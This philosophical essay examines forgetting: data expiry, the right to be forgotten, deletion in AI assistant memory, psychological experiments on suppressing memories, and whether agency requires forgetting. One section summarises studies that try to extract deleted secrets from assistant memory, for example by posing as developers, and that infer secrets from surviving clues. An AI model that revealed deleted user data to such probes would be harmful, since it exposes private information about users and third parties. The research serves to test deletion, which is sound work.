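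Spinuzzi (2007) called the proposal "hamfisted" and observed that many internet users seek out lasting records to preserve their identities. This is a good objection to a compulsory short default, but Mayer-Schönberger would let such people choose distant expiration dates.

Deletion can also serve the powerful. A review of *Delete* for records managers predicted that they would find its message familiar, because organisations already use schedules that tell them when to destroy records. Blanchette points out that these schedules help define what a corporation can be held liable for, and he quotes the scholar Oscar Gandy, who asked why fictional persons should already have rights that natural persons still long for. Muldoon made a similar complaint about states that forget their own crimes. A rule that let everyone delete equally would most help those with the most to hide, so the case for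 designed forgetting is much stronger for records about private individuals than for the records of institutions.

Historians lose evidence too. Blanchette describes a bankrupt Silicon Valley law firm, Brobeck, Phleger & Harrison, whose millions of records cover thousands of internet start-ups. Historians could not use the records because they were confidential. The historian David Kirsch helped set up a closed archive to keep them. It may never open most of the files to historians, but it could let social scientists answer general questions without revealing any client's secrets.

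Hiding a record, as a closed archive does, often works as well as erasing it for giving people a second chance. A young offender whose record a court has sealed can apply for a job as if it did not exist, provided that the court controls every copy. Hiding offers less protection against abuse of power, because whoever controls the records can later decide to open them. A thief could also steal them. Erasing protects people from future governments as well as the present one, but historians lose the record entirely.

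Digital memory is also less perfect than Mayer-Schönberger assumed. Blanchette and Johnson quote an archivist in Westchester County, New York, who could still read a record book from 1684 but not computer tapes from 1977. Such accidental loss cannot replace designed forgetting, because it destroys useful records as well as harmful ones.

### What European law adopted

The best-known legal remedy hides information without erasing it. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper, *La Vanguardia*, published two notices about an auction of property to recover the debts of Mario Costeja González. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, excessive or no longer relevant. This right can give way if the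 public has a strong interest in finding the information, for instance because the person is a politician.

The newspaper's pages stayed online, and anyone who searched for old property auctions could still find them, but an employer who searched only for the man's name would not. This remedy fits the harm better than an expiry date would, because the harm came from how easily people could find the notices. It would also have suited Feldmar, whose article could have stayed in its journal. It did Costeja González little good, since the case made his old debts widely known.

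The European Union went further in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. A person can require an organisation to erase data about her if, for example, it no longer needs them for the purpose it collected them for, or if she withdraws the consent it relied on. The exceptions meet several of the objections to deletion by covering freedom of expression, legal duties, public health, legal claims, and archives or research that erasure would seriously impair. Marta's university could therefore refuse to erase a complaint if it needed the record to defend itself in court.

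Article 17 mostly relies on individuals to request erasure, so it does not restore forgetting as the default. Another rule in the same regulation comes closer to Mayer-Schönberger's idea, since it forbids organisations from keeping identifiable personal data longer than their purpose requires. However, the rule sets no fixed period, and the organisation makes the first judgment about how long it needs the data.

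### Asking an assistant to forget

AI assistants with memory make deletion harder because they store their own notes as well as the user's words. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, it warned users that deleting a chat would not erase the memories saved from it, which they had to delete separately.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains how such memories multiply. The software gives a language model new messages and related older memories, and the model writes new facts or summaries to store. These go into later prompts, so the model writes memories from memories. In one test, 2,795 messages produced 967 of them. Deleted text may also survive in backups and index files. The researchers read the code of mem0, a widely used memory program, and found that it copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

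In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in users' past conversations, deleted them in different ways, and then tried to make the assistant reveal them by asking directly, asking indirectly and posing as developers. The table gives the share of codes they still recovered from two models, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini.

| What the memory stored | No deletion | Original messages cleaned | Summaries cleaned too |
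|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages (Gemma) | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts (Gemma) | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| One-sentence summaries (Gemma) | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Original messages (GPT-4o-mini) | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts (GPT-4o-mini) | 20% | 22% | 0% |

Summarising alone made most of the codes unrecoverable, because the summaries left them out. But if a summary included a code, deleting the original message made no measurable difference. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, purging the code everywhere and replacing it with a redaction mark all worked equally well. The deletion tests covered only fifty conversations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a random code is easier to trace than an ordinary secret, which a summary may paraphrase.

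It may also be possible to infer an ordinary secret from messages that never state it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets and scattered clues into long conversations. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name its owner, and a dinner record might name the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted every message that stated a secret, and everything derived from those messages, the assistants answered fewer questions about it. But given the surviving clues, the same model could still work out 85 to 99 per cent of the secrets. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39 to 76 per cent of the secrets were still recoverable.

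They had built in plenty of overlapping clues, so these figures show how badly deletion can fail rather than how often it does. Their two tests also distinguish a memory that is gone from one that is only out of reach, which Ricoeur thought nobody could do from within. An assistant that fails to answer may still have the information, and a user who sees only the answers may wrongly believe it is gone.

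Some memory systems also discard information to improve an agent's performance, but the argument here concerns the interests of the people whose information the agent stores, who may include people who never used it. If Marta tells her AI assistant about a colleague's illness, she can ask it to forget what she said, but the colleague probably doesn't know that the information was stored.

Erasing something a model learned in training, which researchers call *machine unlearning*, is even harder, because training spreads the information across numerical weights that the model also uses for everything else.

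## Does the mind actively forget? The psychological evidence

Nietzsche thought the human mind had an active mechanism for forgetting, which he compared to a doorkeeper that shuts experiences out of consciousness, but he supported the idea mainly with comparisons. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people can forget on purpose, and whether the mind also actively causes some unintentional forgetting.

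Such an experiment can't establish active forgetting just by showing that people remember less. A person may fail to recall a word because she never learned it properly, because her frame of mind has changed since she learned it, or because another word comes to mind first. None of this requires a power of forgetting. Psychologists who believe in such a power usually call it *inhibition*, meaning that the mind makes the memory itself harder to reach.

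### Telling people to forget

Robert Bjork was among the first to study *directed forgetting*, which is poorer memory for material that an experimenter has told people to forget. *Forgetting Unwanted Memories* describes the two usual procedures. In the item method, people see words or pictures one at a time, each followed by a cue to remember or forget it. The experimenter later tests them on every item, including those they were cued to forget.

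The effect can be quite small. *Directed forgetting of pictures of everyday objects* tested 62 people, who recognised 76 per cent of the pictures with a "remember" cue and 72 per cent of those with a "forget" cue. This difference gives a *d* of 0.41, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

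Weak learning may explain most of this. People can hold each picture in mind until the cue appears, and then go over only the ones they will need. A student who stops taking notes when the lecturer says a topic won't be in the exam will also remember less of it, but she has not forgotten anything she had learned.

The list method makes this explanation harder to apply, because the instruction comes only after people have studied a whole list of words, such as *tree*, *iron* and *nose*. Some are then told to keep remembering the list, and others are told they can forget it. Everyone studies a second list and takes a test on both. According to *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, people told to forget typically recall less of the first list and more of the second. In *Probing the causal involvement of dlPFC in directed forgetting using rTMS*, the loss on the first list averaged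 12 percentage points in one test and 22 in another, although the groups were small and people differed widely. The gain on the second list resembles the benefit Nietzsche claimed for forgetting, that it makes room for something new.

A change in people's state of mind could produce both the loss and the gain. In 2002 Lili Sahakyan and Colleen Kelley asked some people, between the two lists, to imagine what they would do if they were invisible. Nobody told them to forget anything, but they too recalled less of the first list and more of the second. The instruction to forget may work the same way, by prompting people to think about something else. When they later try to recall the first list, they are no longer in the state of mind in which they learned it.

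Abel, Kuchler and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *List-method directed forgetting* that the instruction to forget causes forgetting only if people then learn a second list, whether the test comes three or twenty minutes later. If the instruction alone triggered forgetting, people should remember the first list less well even when no second list followed. The finding fits the advice of Höffding, whose textbook Nietzsche used, that people can displace an unwelcome idea only with other ideas. A defender of inhibition can reply that the mind suppresses old material only when something new competes with it.

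*Does Amount of Pre-cue Encoding Modulate Selective List Method Directed Forgetting?* (Kliegl, Pastötter and Bäuml, 2020) provides better evidence for inhibition. Participants learned a relevant list and an irrelevant one, and were then told to forget only the irrelevant list. They forgot that list and remembered the relevant one, whether each list had six words or twelve. A general change in their frame of mind should have harmed their memory for both lists, since they had learned both before the instruction.

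Basu relied on experiments of this kind when she argued that people have some control over what they forget, but the experiments support her only in part. The forgetting appears when people have to recall the first list, but not when they only have to recognise its words. If Marta forgot her colleague's medical file in this way, she might not be able to say what was in it, but she would still recognise the diagnosis if somebody mentioned it.

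### Forgetting through remembering

Some forgetting happens while people are trying to remember. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork demonstrated this in 1994. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* describes their procedure. People study pairs of a category and an example, such as *food–bread*, *food–cherry* and *drinks–Scotch*. They then practise recalling half the examples from half the categories, with hints such as *food–b*. After a delay, they try to recall everything.

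They do best on *bread*, which they have practised, but worse on *cherry* than on *Scotch*, although they practised neither. In the 1994 study people recalled about 38 per cent of words like *cherry* and about 49 per cent of words like *Scotch*. Psychologists call this *retrieval-induced forgetting*. It also occurs outside word lists. The review *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* mentions eyewitness testimony and people's memories of their own lives. If Marta repeatedly explained the budget decisions from the staff meeting to colleagues, she might later find it harder to recall what else people said there, perhaps including the insult.

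Anderson and the Bjorks explained the effect by inhibition. When someone tries to recall *bread*, *cherry* also comes to mind as a food and gets in the way, so the mind suppresses it, and the suppression lasts. The rival explanation is blocking. Practice strengthens the memory of *bread* so much that it comes to mind first whenever the person thinks of food, which keeps them from recalling *cherry*.

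*Is retrieval success a necessary condition for retrieval-induced forgetting?* (2006) gave people hints that no word could satisfy. They searched their memories and found nothing, so no practised word could have grown stronger and blocked the others. They still forgot some of the related words they had studied, as one would expect if the search itself suppresses competing words.

Another argument for inhibition is weaker. It assumes that if blocking caused the forgetting, the people who gained most from practice would also forget most, and researchers found no such correlation. Raaijmakers (2016), in *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, ran large computer simulations of a memory without inhibition. The simulated experiments usually showed no significant correlation either, so its absence is not evidence against blocking. The mechanism is still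 disputed, but the forgetting itself appears across many materials and procedures.

### Refusing to think of a word

Directed-forgetting experiments leave people free to choose how they forget. Anderson and Collin Green wanted to know what happens specifically when people face a reminder and refuse to let the memory come. For *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (2001), they devised the *think/no-think* task, which has three stages.

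1. People learn forty pairs of unrelated words, such as *ordeal–roach*, until they can recall at least half of the second words when they see the first.
2. They see some of the first words again, one at a time. For certain words they must say the partner aloud. For others they must look at the word for four seconds without letting its partner enter their minds, and a beep sounds if they say it by mistake. They do this once, eight times or sixteen times for a given word. Some pairs do not appear at all in this stage, and these serve as the baseline.
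3. They try to recall the partner of every word, including the ones they suppressed.

Thirty-two students took part in each of the first three experiments. They recalled fewer of the words they had suppressed sixteen times than of the baseline words, and the more often they had suppressed a word, the less likely they were to recall it. Sixteen suppressions took about a minute in total. It was as if Marta had passed her colleague's door sixteen times, kept the insult out of her mind each time, and then found the insult harder to recall than if she had never seen the door.

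The design deals fairly well with the other explanations. People learned the suppressed pairs and the baseline pairs in the same way, before they knew which they would have to suppress, so weak learning cannot explain the difference. They also learned and recalled both kinds in the same sessions, so a general change of mental context is an unlikely cause.

Interference is harder to exclude. While looking at *ordeal*, people might have thought of something else, such as exams, and *exams* might then have come to mind in place of *roach*. Anderson and Green therefore gave people a second test with a new hint, *insect r*, which had no connection with exams. People did worse on this test too, and Anderson and Green concluded that suppression had affected the memory of *roach* itself. The second test doesn't fully exclude interference, because someone who sees *insect r* may think back to *ordeal*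 and experience the same interference.

Anderson and Green also tested whether people were merely withholding words they remembered. The forgetting remained when they paid for correct answers in the second experiment, and when they led people in the third to believe that suppressed words would be *easier* to recall. In a fourth experiment, with sixteen students, they changed the second stage so that people recalled the word silently and only avoided saying it. This caused no forgetting, so the earlier effect apparently depended on keeping the word out of mind.

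Later brain scans suggest how people suppress memories. In *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014) reviewed evidence that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control, reduces activity in the hippocampus, which people depend on to recall past events. This supports the claim that suppressing a memory is an active process, but it doesn't establish how much people forget as a result.

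### The failed replications

Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. In *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues (2006) reported three experiments with the same sort of word pairs, the same numbers of repetitions and both kinds of test. They found no reliable forgetting in any of the three and concluded that the effect was not robust. In 2020 Ineke Wessel and colleagues took early replication attempts and reanalysed the data in many different ways. They found that whether the effect was statistically significant depended on how researchers had chosen to analyse the data.

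Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, removed that freedom by fixing their methods and analysis in advance. They tested 150 people online while an experimenter watched each of them over a video call. Practice greatly improved recall, so people had evidently followed the task, but suppression made almost no difference (*d* = 0.03 with the original hints and 0.06 with the new ones). They calculated that the results with the original hints were about eight times as likely if suppression had no effect as if it had one.

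The online setting may have mattered. A later laboratory version of the study did find significant forgetting, according to a student thesis by Herholz, *Suppression-Induced Forgetting Online and In-Person*. In the most recent laboratory study, *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall* (2026), Wolsink, Jacob and Merz tested eighty people in Bochum, with ten suppressions for each word. The forgetting was only just significant by the usual test, and a second analysis, which weighed the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, favoured neither. They also suspected that suppressed memories might return more slowly, but found no clear sign of this.

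Single studies can miss a small effect. Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders*, combined 96 results from 25 studies and put the average effect size in healthy people at about 0.3. Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, a preprint with the widest coverage so far, combined 500 results from 120 studies. They estimated an effect size (*d*) of about 0.2 to 0.4, or a loss of around six percentage points when people had to recall the words and two to four when they had to recognise them. The effect was larger for personal memories and worries about the future than for words or images. When people were tested with the original hints, it was also larger if they had suppressed each item more often.

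Averages like these are probably too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Wiechert and colleagues cite research in which meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large, on average, as replications did. Clark and colleagues also found that results varied a great deal between studies, so their average is a poor guide to what the next experiment will find. Still, a nonexistent effect would be unlikely to persist across 120 studies, and some of the largest studies casting doubt on the effect used word pairs, for which it is weakest. Suppression probably causes a little forgetting under favourable conditions, but nobody yet knows exactly which conditions those are.

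Even when an experiment succeeds, people can still recall most of the memories. *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?* reported a *d* of 0.45, well above the usual average. The table shows the share of words that people recalled when given the original hints.

| Study | Baseline words | Suppressed words |
|---|---|---|
| *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?* | 83.2% | 74.9% |
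| Wiechert and colleagues | 79.1% | 78.6% |
| Wolsink and colleagues | 89% | 87% |

In all three, people still recalled about three quarters or more of the words they had repeatedly refused to think about. By Walker's standard, which requires a memory to stay out of reach for as long as it would do harm, most of these attempts to forget failed.

### White bears and rehearsed fears

An older line of research suggests that trying not to think of something can make the thought come back more often. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. People rang the bell repeatedly. When the researchers then let them think of white bears, they did so more often than people who had been free to from the start. Wegner later argued that suppression involves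 two processes. One looks for distractions, while the other keeps checking for the unwanted thought, which makes it more likely to return. On his account, anything that tires or occupies the mind weakens the first process while the second continues.

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, partly supports this theory. People thought of the forbidden subject more often after they stopped suppressing it, whether or not they had a second task. While they were still suppressing it, they thought of it more often only if they had a second task.

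*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* points out that the two procedures differ substantially and lead to contradictory conclusions. Part of the conflict may come from what they measure. Wegner counted how often a thought occurs to people, while Anderson's think/no-think task measures whether they can recall a word when they try. A thought could become more frequent for a while without becoming easier to recall, or the reverse. Wegner's instruction also names the thing people must avoid, so remembering the instruction means thinking of a bear. In the think/no-think task, people see *ordeal* and can obey without ever thinking of *roach*. If Marta tells herself on the way to work not to think about the insult, she is doing what Wegner's participants did. If she passes her colleague's door and keeps her mind on the day's teaching, she is doing something closer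 to Anderson's task.

Drawing on the white bear experiment, many therapists advise anxious patients not to suppress their thoughts. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested the opposite advice during the Covid-19 pandemic. They trained 120 adults in 16 countries online for three days. Some practised suppressing their fears and others practised suppressing neutral thoughts. The comparison was fair because both groups practised suppression.

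The suppressed fears did not rebound. People remembered them less well and found them less vivid and less frightening. After the training they reported less anxiety and depression, and their depression was still lower three months later. People who were anxious by temperament, or who had symptoms of post-traumatic stress from the pandemic, benefited the most.

These results are promising but rely heavily on participants' own reports, and people who have worked hard at a treatment may expect to feel better. The method also comes from the laboratory that invented the think/no-think task, so tests by other groups would be valuable. The finding about anxious people is surprising because the meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues found that people with psychological disorders were worse at forgetting through suppression. Perhaps they have more to gain from practice because they start out less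 skilled.

The training may have helped without causing much forgetting. A person who is less frightened by a thought has some relief, even if she can still recall it well. Such relief is closer to Ricoeur's carefree memory, or to Margalit's forgiver who remembers her anger without reliving it, than to the loss of a memory.

### What happens in the brain

Biologists have found firmer evidence that forgetting can be an active process, though in much simpler animals. Fruit flies learn to avoid a smell paired with electric shocks, but they usually lose much of this memory within hours. In 2010 Yichun Shuai, Yi Zhong and colleagues blocked a protein called Rac, and the memory lasted for more than a day. When they made Rac more active in the neurons that hold such memories, the flies forgot faster. Two years later, Jacob Berry, Ronald Davis and colleagues found that certain neurons that release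 dopamine, a chemical messenger also needed for learning, keep signalling after training and weaken the memory. Silencing these neurons after training improved the flies' memory.

Part of the flies' forgetting comes from a mechanism, because if their memories had simply been decaying, there would have been nothing to switch off. The mechanism uses specific molecules and cells, and its speed depends on how active they are.

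Other experiments concern memories that seem lost but survive. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues trained mice to fear a chamber and marked the brain cells active during the training. The researchers then gave some of the mice a drug that stops new memories from becoming stable. The next day these mice showed little fear in the chamber, but they froze in fear when the researchers switched on the marked cells with light.

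This is striking support for Ricoeur's idea of reserve forgetting. It goes beyond the evidence from cues and relearning, because no reminder in the mice's surroundings had brought the memory back. Ricoeur points out that nobody can tell from within whether a forgotten memory still exists, but here researchers could find out from outside. However, the drug caused a kind of amnesia, and ordinary forgetting may leave less behind. The experiment shows that some inaccessible memories persist in the brain but gives no reason to think that all do.

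### How far this supports Nietzsche

The fruit fly evidence supports Nietzsche's claim that forgetting is not mere inertia, at least for some forgetting in some animals. But a process can be active in this sense without being selective in the way his account requires. The proteins that erode a fly's memory of a dangerous smell don't protect the fly from anything, and it might well be better off remembering.

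The think/no-think task is weaker evidence for Nietzsche's view than its fame suggests. Participants know what they are trying to keep out of mind and make an effort to do so. This is what Walker calls forgetting on purpose, whereas Nietzsche's doorkeeper works unnoticed. Anderson and Green also presented their result as a possible model of Freud's repression, which hardly resembles Nietzsche's healthy forgetting. They did suggest that a person might begin by suppressing a memory deliberately and end up doing so from habit. If so, people could in effect train themselves to forget in something like the way Nietzsche describes, but Anderson and Green's experiments did not test this.

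Retrieval-induced forgetting comes closer to what Nietzsche described. Participants in those experiments don't want to forget *cherry* or notice that they are forgetting it, and the forgetting seems to serve their current task. If inhibition is the right explanation, the mind suppresses memories that compete with that task, which is much of what Nietzsche wanted from an oligarchy of a few governing functions. But this mechanism suppresses any competing memory, whether or not it matters to the person. It would suppress an old friend's name as readily as an insult if either interfered with Marta's recall of another name.

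None of the three procedures tests the doorkeeper's main job, which Nietzsche said was to keep experiences from entering consciousness. The people in these experiments had consciously studied every word before they forgot any. The experiments also provide little evidence about digestion, by which an experience is supposed to become part of a person and stop troubling him. The fears of Mamat and Anderson's participants lost some of their force, but that came from three days of deliberate practice.

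There is even less evidence on whether agents need such a faculty. To find out, psychologists would have to compare people who can suppress memories with people who can't, and see whether the second group acts, plans or keeps promises less well. People with psychological disorders do suppress memories less effectively, and someone whom memories constantly interrupt resembles Nietzsche's dyspeptic. But anxiety or depression could make suppression harder, rather than the reverse, and a memory test with word pairs cannot show which came first.

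## Does agency require forgetting or only benefit from it?

The constitutive thesis states that nothing could be an agent unless it were able to forget. If psychologists found that people who are bad at suppressing memories also plan badly and break their promises, that would tell us about people, but not about every possible agent. Even a survey of every agent in the world couldn't establish the thesis, because a trait that all existing agents share may not be necessary for agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* states that all thinkers with bodies have imperfect memory and recall, but they also have imperfect eyesight, which nobody considers a requirement for agency.

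An agent here is something that acts for reasons and keeps its purposes over time. The constitutive thesis has to be about an *ability* to forget, because an agent that began to exist a minute ago may not have forgotten anything yet. It also has to specify what forgetting is. Forgetting could mean losing memories for good, putting them out of reach for a time, or merely leaving them alone while they stay within reach. Showing that agents must leave most of their memories alone doesn't show that they must be able to lose any. Much of the thesis's appeal comes from treating these different claims as the same.

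People connect four goods with forgetting, and each suggests an argument for the thesis. The arguments about action and promising come mainly from Nietzsche, and Walker has developed the ones about renewal and the self.

### Acting on a small part of the past

On Saturday morning Marta sits down to read Tomas's manuscript. She could recall hundreds of other Saturdays, other manuscripts and other plans for a free day. If all of them bore on her choice, she would never open the file. So it may seem that she can act only because she has forgotten most of them. Nietzsche's man, by contrast, remembered everything and hardly dared to lift a finger.

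But planning can also keep most of the past out of a decision. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design based on plans for an agent, human or artificial, that has limited time to think. The design draws on Michael Bratman's philosophy of action, in which making a plan commits a person to it. The plan gives her the problem of how to carry it out and limits the options she has to consider.

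Marta's plan to read the manuscript leads her to think about means, such as printing it or reading it on a screen. Unrelated options also turn up, such as a friend's invitation to the coast. Before she deliberates, a filter removes options that are incompatible with her existing plans. She can therefore weigh printing the manuscript against reading it on a screen, but ordinarily she doesn't weigh a day at the coast, because it conflicts with her plan. A separate mechanism, the filter override, allows for exceptions. If the friend rings from a hospital, the override suspends the plan and Marta deliberates after all.

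The filter saves thinking only if it works quickly, so it will sometimes make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call a filter leaky if it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans, and clogged if it blocks options that don't. Even a perfect filter can block an option that the agent would have changed her plan for if she had thought about it. They describe such a case, in which the option is incompatible with the plan and triggers no override. The trip to the coast might have been the best day of Marta's year. But if she reconsidered her plans at every unexpected event, they would save her little thinking.

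None of this involves forgetting the past. Marta knows that the coast is lovely in June and would say so if anyone asked. The filter only keeps the trip out of her deliberation, and it works only while she retains her plan. She has to ignore much of what she knows, but she doesn't have to lose it or become unable to recall it.

Even this much may be necessary only for agents with limits. Real agents need to restrict their deliberation because the world changes while they think. Bratman and colleagues allow that an idealised agent without limits could perhaps work out at every instant which available action was best. Such an agent could take its whole past into account, find nearly all of it irrelevant, and read the manuscript. Bratman adds in *Rational Planning Agency* that plans help us organise our lives over time and with other people. An unlimited agent might therefore still make plans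 so that slower agents could rely on it, but it would then need to remember those plans. The argument from action, like Harman's principle of clutter avoidance, is restricted to minds with limited time.

### Promising without a tendency to let go

Nietzsche presents making promises as the achievement of a forgetful animal. A defender of the constitutive thesis could argue that keeping a promise means holding on to something one would otherwise forget, much as courage means acting well despite fear. On this view, an agent that never forgot anything could not make a promise, just as a creature incapable of fear could not be brave.

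However, even an agent with perfect recall could lose the will to do what it had promised. Keeping a promise also probably does not require any struggle. If Marta spends five months looking forward to reading the manuscript and then enjoys it, she has kept her promise, although she may deserve less credit.

If a promise doesn't work by overcoming forgetfulness, something else must explain how it can withstand later reasons for breaking it. Joseph Raz, from whom Margalit took the idea of an exclusionary reason, had an explanation that doesn't require forgetting. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that for Raz a promise gives the person who makes it a *protected reason*, which combines a new reason to do what she said with a reason not to let certain other considerations lead her to break her word.

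Heuer's example is a promise to meet a friend for lunch. On the day, she is a bit tired and a neighbour invites her to a nice brunch. These are good reasons not to go to the lunch, but the promise excludes them, so she shouldn't stay away because of them. It does not exclude every reason, and an elderly relative's urgent need for her help may justify breaking it. She also does nothing wrong if she keeps the promise because she expects to enjoy the lunch rather than out of duty.

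If Tomas had only asked Marta to read his manuscript, she could have weighed his need against her own tiredness. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, notes that on Raz's view a request adds a reason to act but doesn't exclude any reasons against it.

Excluded reasons remain reasons. In an example of Raz's, Colin promises his wife to choose their son's school by considering only what is good for the boy. Suppose the best school is expensive and far away. Colin ought to choose it, but Heuer points out that the fees and the long journey are still burdens he has reason to avoid. He would have been lucky if the cheap school nearby had been the best one, which would be hard to explain if his promise had cancelled his interest in saving money. Adams similarly treats regret as a telling sign that a reason survives its exclusion (*In defense of exclusionary reasons*). Forgetting about the fees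 would also have kept them from influencing Colin's choice, but he might then have been unable to pay them.

Philosophers disagree about what these reasons exclude. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, compares three answers, using the example of someone who has rightly decided to spend his holiday on Santorini. The decision may exclude acting on the attractions of another place, such as the sandy beaches of Chalkidiki. It may exclude even thinking about those beaches. Or it may exclude reconsidering where to go.

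Deciding would require something like forgetting if it excluded even thinking about the beaches, but Raz denied that it does. In a passage Heuer quotes, he says that a person may think of the excluded reasons as long as he doesn't base his action on them. Hatzistavrou agrees that someone who has chosen Santorini can idly go over the case for Chalkidiki, but he thinks the decision excludes both acting on that case and seriously reconsidering it. He sets promises aside as too complex for the same article, but the same three answers are available for them.

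Adams argues against Raz that people can't choose which reasons they act on, and he finds it odd to think that a promise to collect someone from the airport is about the driver's motives. He prefers to say that an excluded reason doesn't count towards justifying a certain kind of choice. For example, a hamburger may be as tasty as ever, but its taste gives Kelly, a vegetarian, no justification for eating it. *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?* finds significant difficulties in both of Raz's explanations of why promises create the reasons they do. Moore, who has criticised the concept since the 1980s, wonders whether Raz himself had stopped using it to explain promises by 2021. He mentions another possibility, that a promise is evidence that our earlier judgement was better than a later one made under temptation.

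The case against the constitutive thesis doesn't depend on who is right about this. Kelly knows what hamburgers taste like, and someone who trusts her earlier judgement has to remember it. On all these accounts, a promise affects what people may do with their reasons, and they can comply without forgetting any of those reasons.

### Changing without losing the past

Walker considers forgetting essential to some kinds of self-renewal. She imagines an academic who wants to become a therapist or a lawyer. As he retrains, he gradually forgets much of what he learned in his old profession. He deliberately banishes the fantasy of becoming a highly respected scholar, and he begins to dress and talk differently without reflecting on it. Walker says that if he struggled to forget, he might be unable to let go of what he used to care about, and so might never come to care about his new path.

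This is hard to reconcile with her claim that people mostly forget what they care about less. If she is right, the academic's old ambition must weaken before he readily forgets it, which makes forgetting partly a result of the change. She also describes how people in therapy go over a painful memory until they no longer care about whatever kept bringing it back, and only then forget it.

Walker answers that the influence runs both ways, because what people forget also changes what they care about. An artist who nurses a sick relative for a long time may forget all about her art and later find that it is no longer central to her life. This is believable, but she need not have lost any memory of being an artist, since months of having no attention to spare for her art would be enough.

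People can also remember an old life in detail and be done with it. Even Augustine, Connerton's example of someone who might have needed to forget, devoted much of the *Confessions* to his life before his conversion. Others can likewise stop defining someone by a deed they still remember, as Arendt's account of forgiveness shows. Forgetting the past altogether could even make renewal harder. If the former academic forgot his first career, he could not explain why he had left it, and he might repeat the mistakes that made him unhappy there. Some people probably can't stop caring about something until they forget it, but for them forgetting is a means to renewal, so their cases support only the instrumental thesis.

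### The person who thinks she is generous

Walker also argues that people need to forget some of what doesn't fit their sense of who they are if that sense is to be coherent. Her example is a person who thinks of herself as especially generous. She remembers giving up her seat on the bus and offering somebody the last biscuit. She must also have forgotten times when she ignored homeless people asking for change, or wanted to help them and did nothing. If agents also need a coherent sense of self to act as one person over time, they need to forget.

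The person in the example needs to forget in order to see herself as generous "without qualification", as Walker puts it. But she could qualify her view instead. She might think that she is generous to her friends and less so to strangers, or that she tries to be generous and often fails. Both descriptions are coherent, and she could accept either while remembering the people she ignored. They would also be more useful to her, since someone who remembers walking past a homeless man can decide to stop next time. The forgetting in Walker's example preserves a simple self-image, which need not be flattering. Walker also describes a depressed person who tries to forget good times so that he can go on believing he is unlovable.

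Walker could reply that every view of oneself leaves something out, since nobody thinking about her own character recalls everything she has done. Walker counts some omissions as forgetting. She says that if you recall a long summer dinner with your family and leave out the colour of the tablecloth, you are forgetting the tablecloth, even if nobody asks about it. By this standard, any self-image requires forgetting. But a person could still be able to recall the episodes she leaves out, and the generous person might remember the homeless man as soon as somebody mentioned him.

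This sense of the word is also looser than Walker's own amended version of Frise's theory, which doesn't count a memory as forgotten just because someone leaves it out. Perhaps she means that the discordant episodes have to be inaccessible. That would be a more interesting claim, but the example of the generous person doesn't support it.

Walker recognises that forgetting can narrow the self as well as hold it together. If people forget what they don't care about, and then care even less about what they have forgotten, their interests may keep shrinking without their choosing it. She answers that they can deliberately stay open to new things. She claims only that forgetting is necessary for a self "typical of human life", so her conclusion, read strictly, doesn't extend to every possible agent.

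### Two agents with the same archive

Imagine two agents, Iris and Olga, who have lived exactly the same life and can recall any moment of it at will. The only difference is that Iris can keep memories from coming to mind when she has no use for them. Olga can't, so whatever she sees or thinks about brings back everything connected with it.

Iris and Olga have each promised to read a manuscript, and on Saturday they sit down to do it. Iris starts on the first page. When she comes to a name she half recognises, she recalls where she heard it and goes back to reading. The same name reminds Olga of everyone she has met who shares it, what each of them said to her, and the rooms they said it in, so by noon she hasn't finished the first paragraph.

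Iris is a counterexample to both the claim that agents must be able to lose memories and the claim that they must be able to put them out of reach. She acts and keeps her promise with her entire past stored and accessible. She could also change her profession or come to a more modest view of her own generosity. Anyone defending either claim would have to find a contradiction in this description, and there doesn't seem to be one. People with hyperthymesia may be partial counterexamples from real life. They still act, and the man Basu cites also forgives, but their memory isn't complete.

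Olga's case seems to show that agents must at least be able to keep memories from coming to mind, but her trouble may only be that she thinks too slowly. Suppose she could think a million times faster, so that all those people and rooms passed through her mind in a fraction of a second. She could notice that none of them had anything to do with the paragraph and read on, so she would be able to act even though every memory still came to mind.

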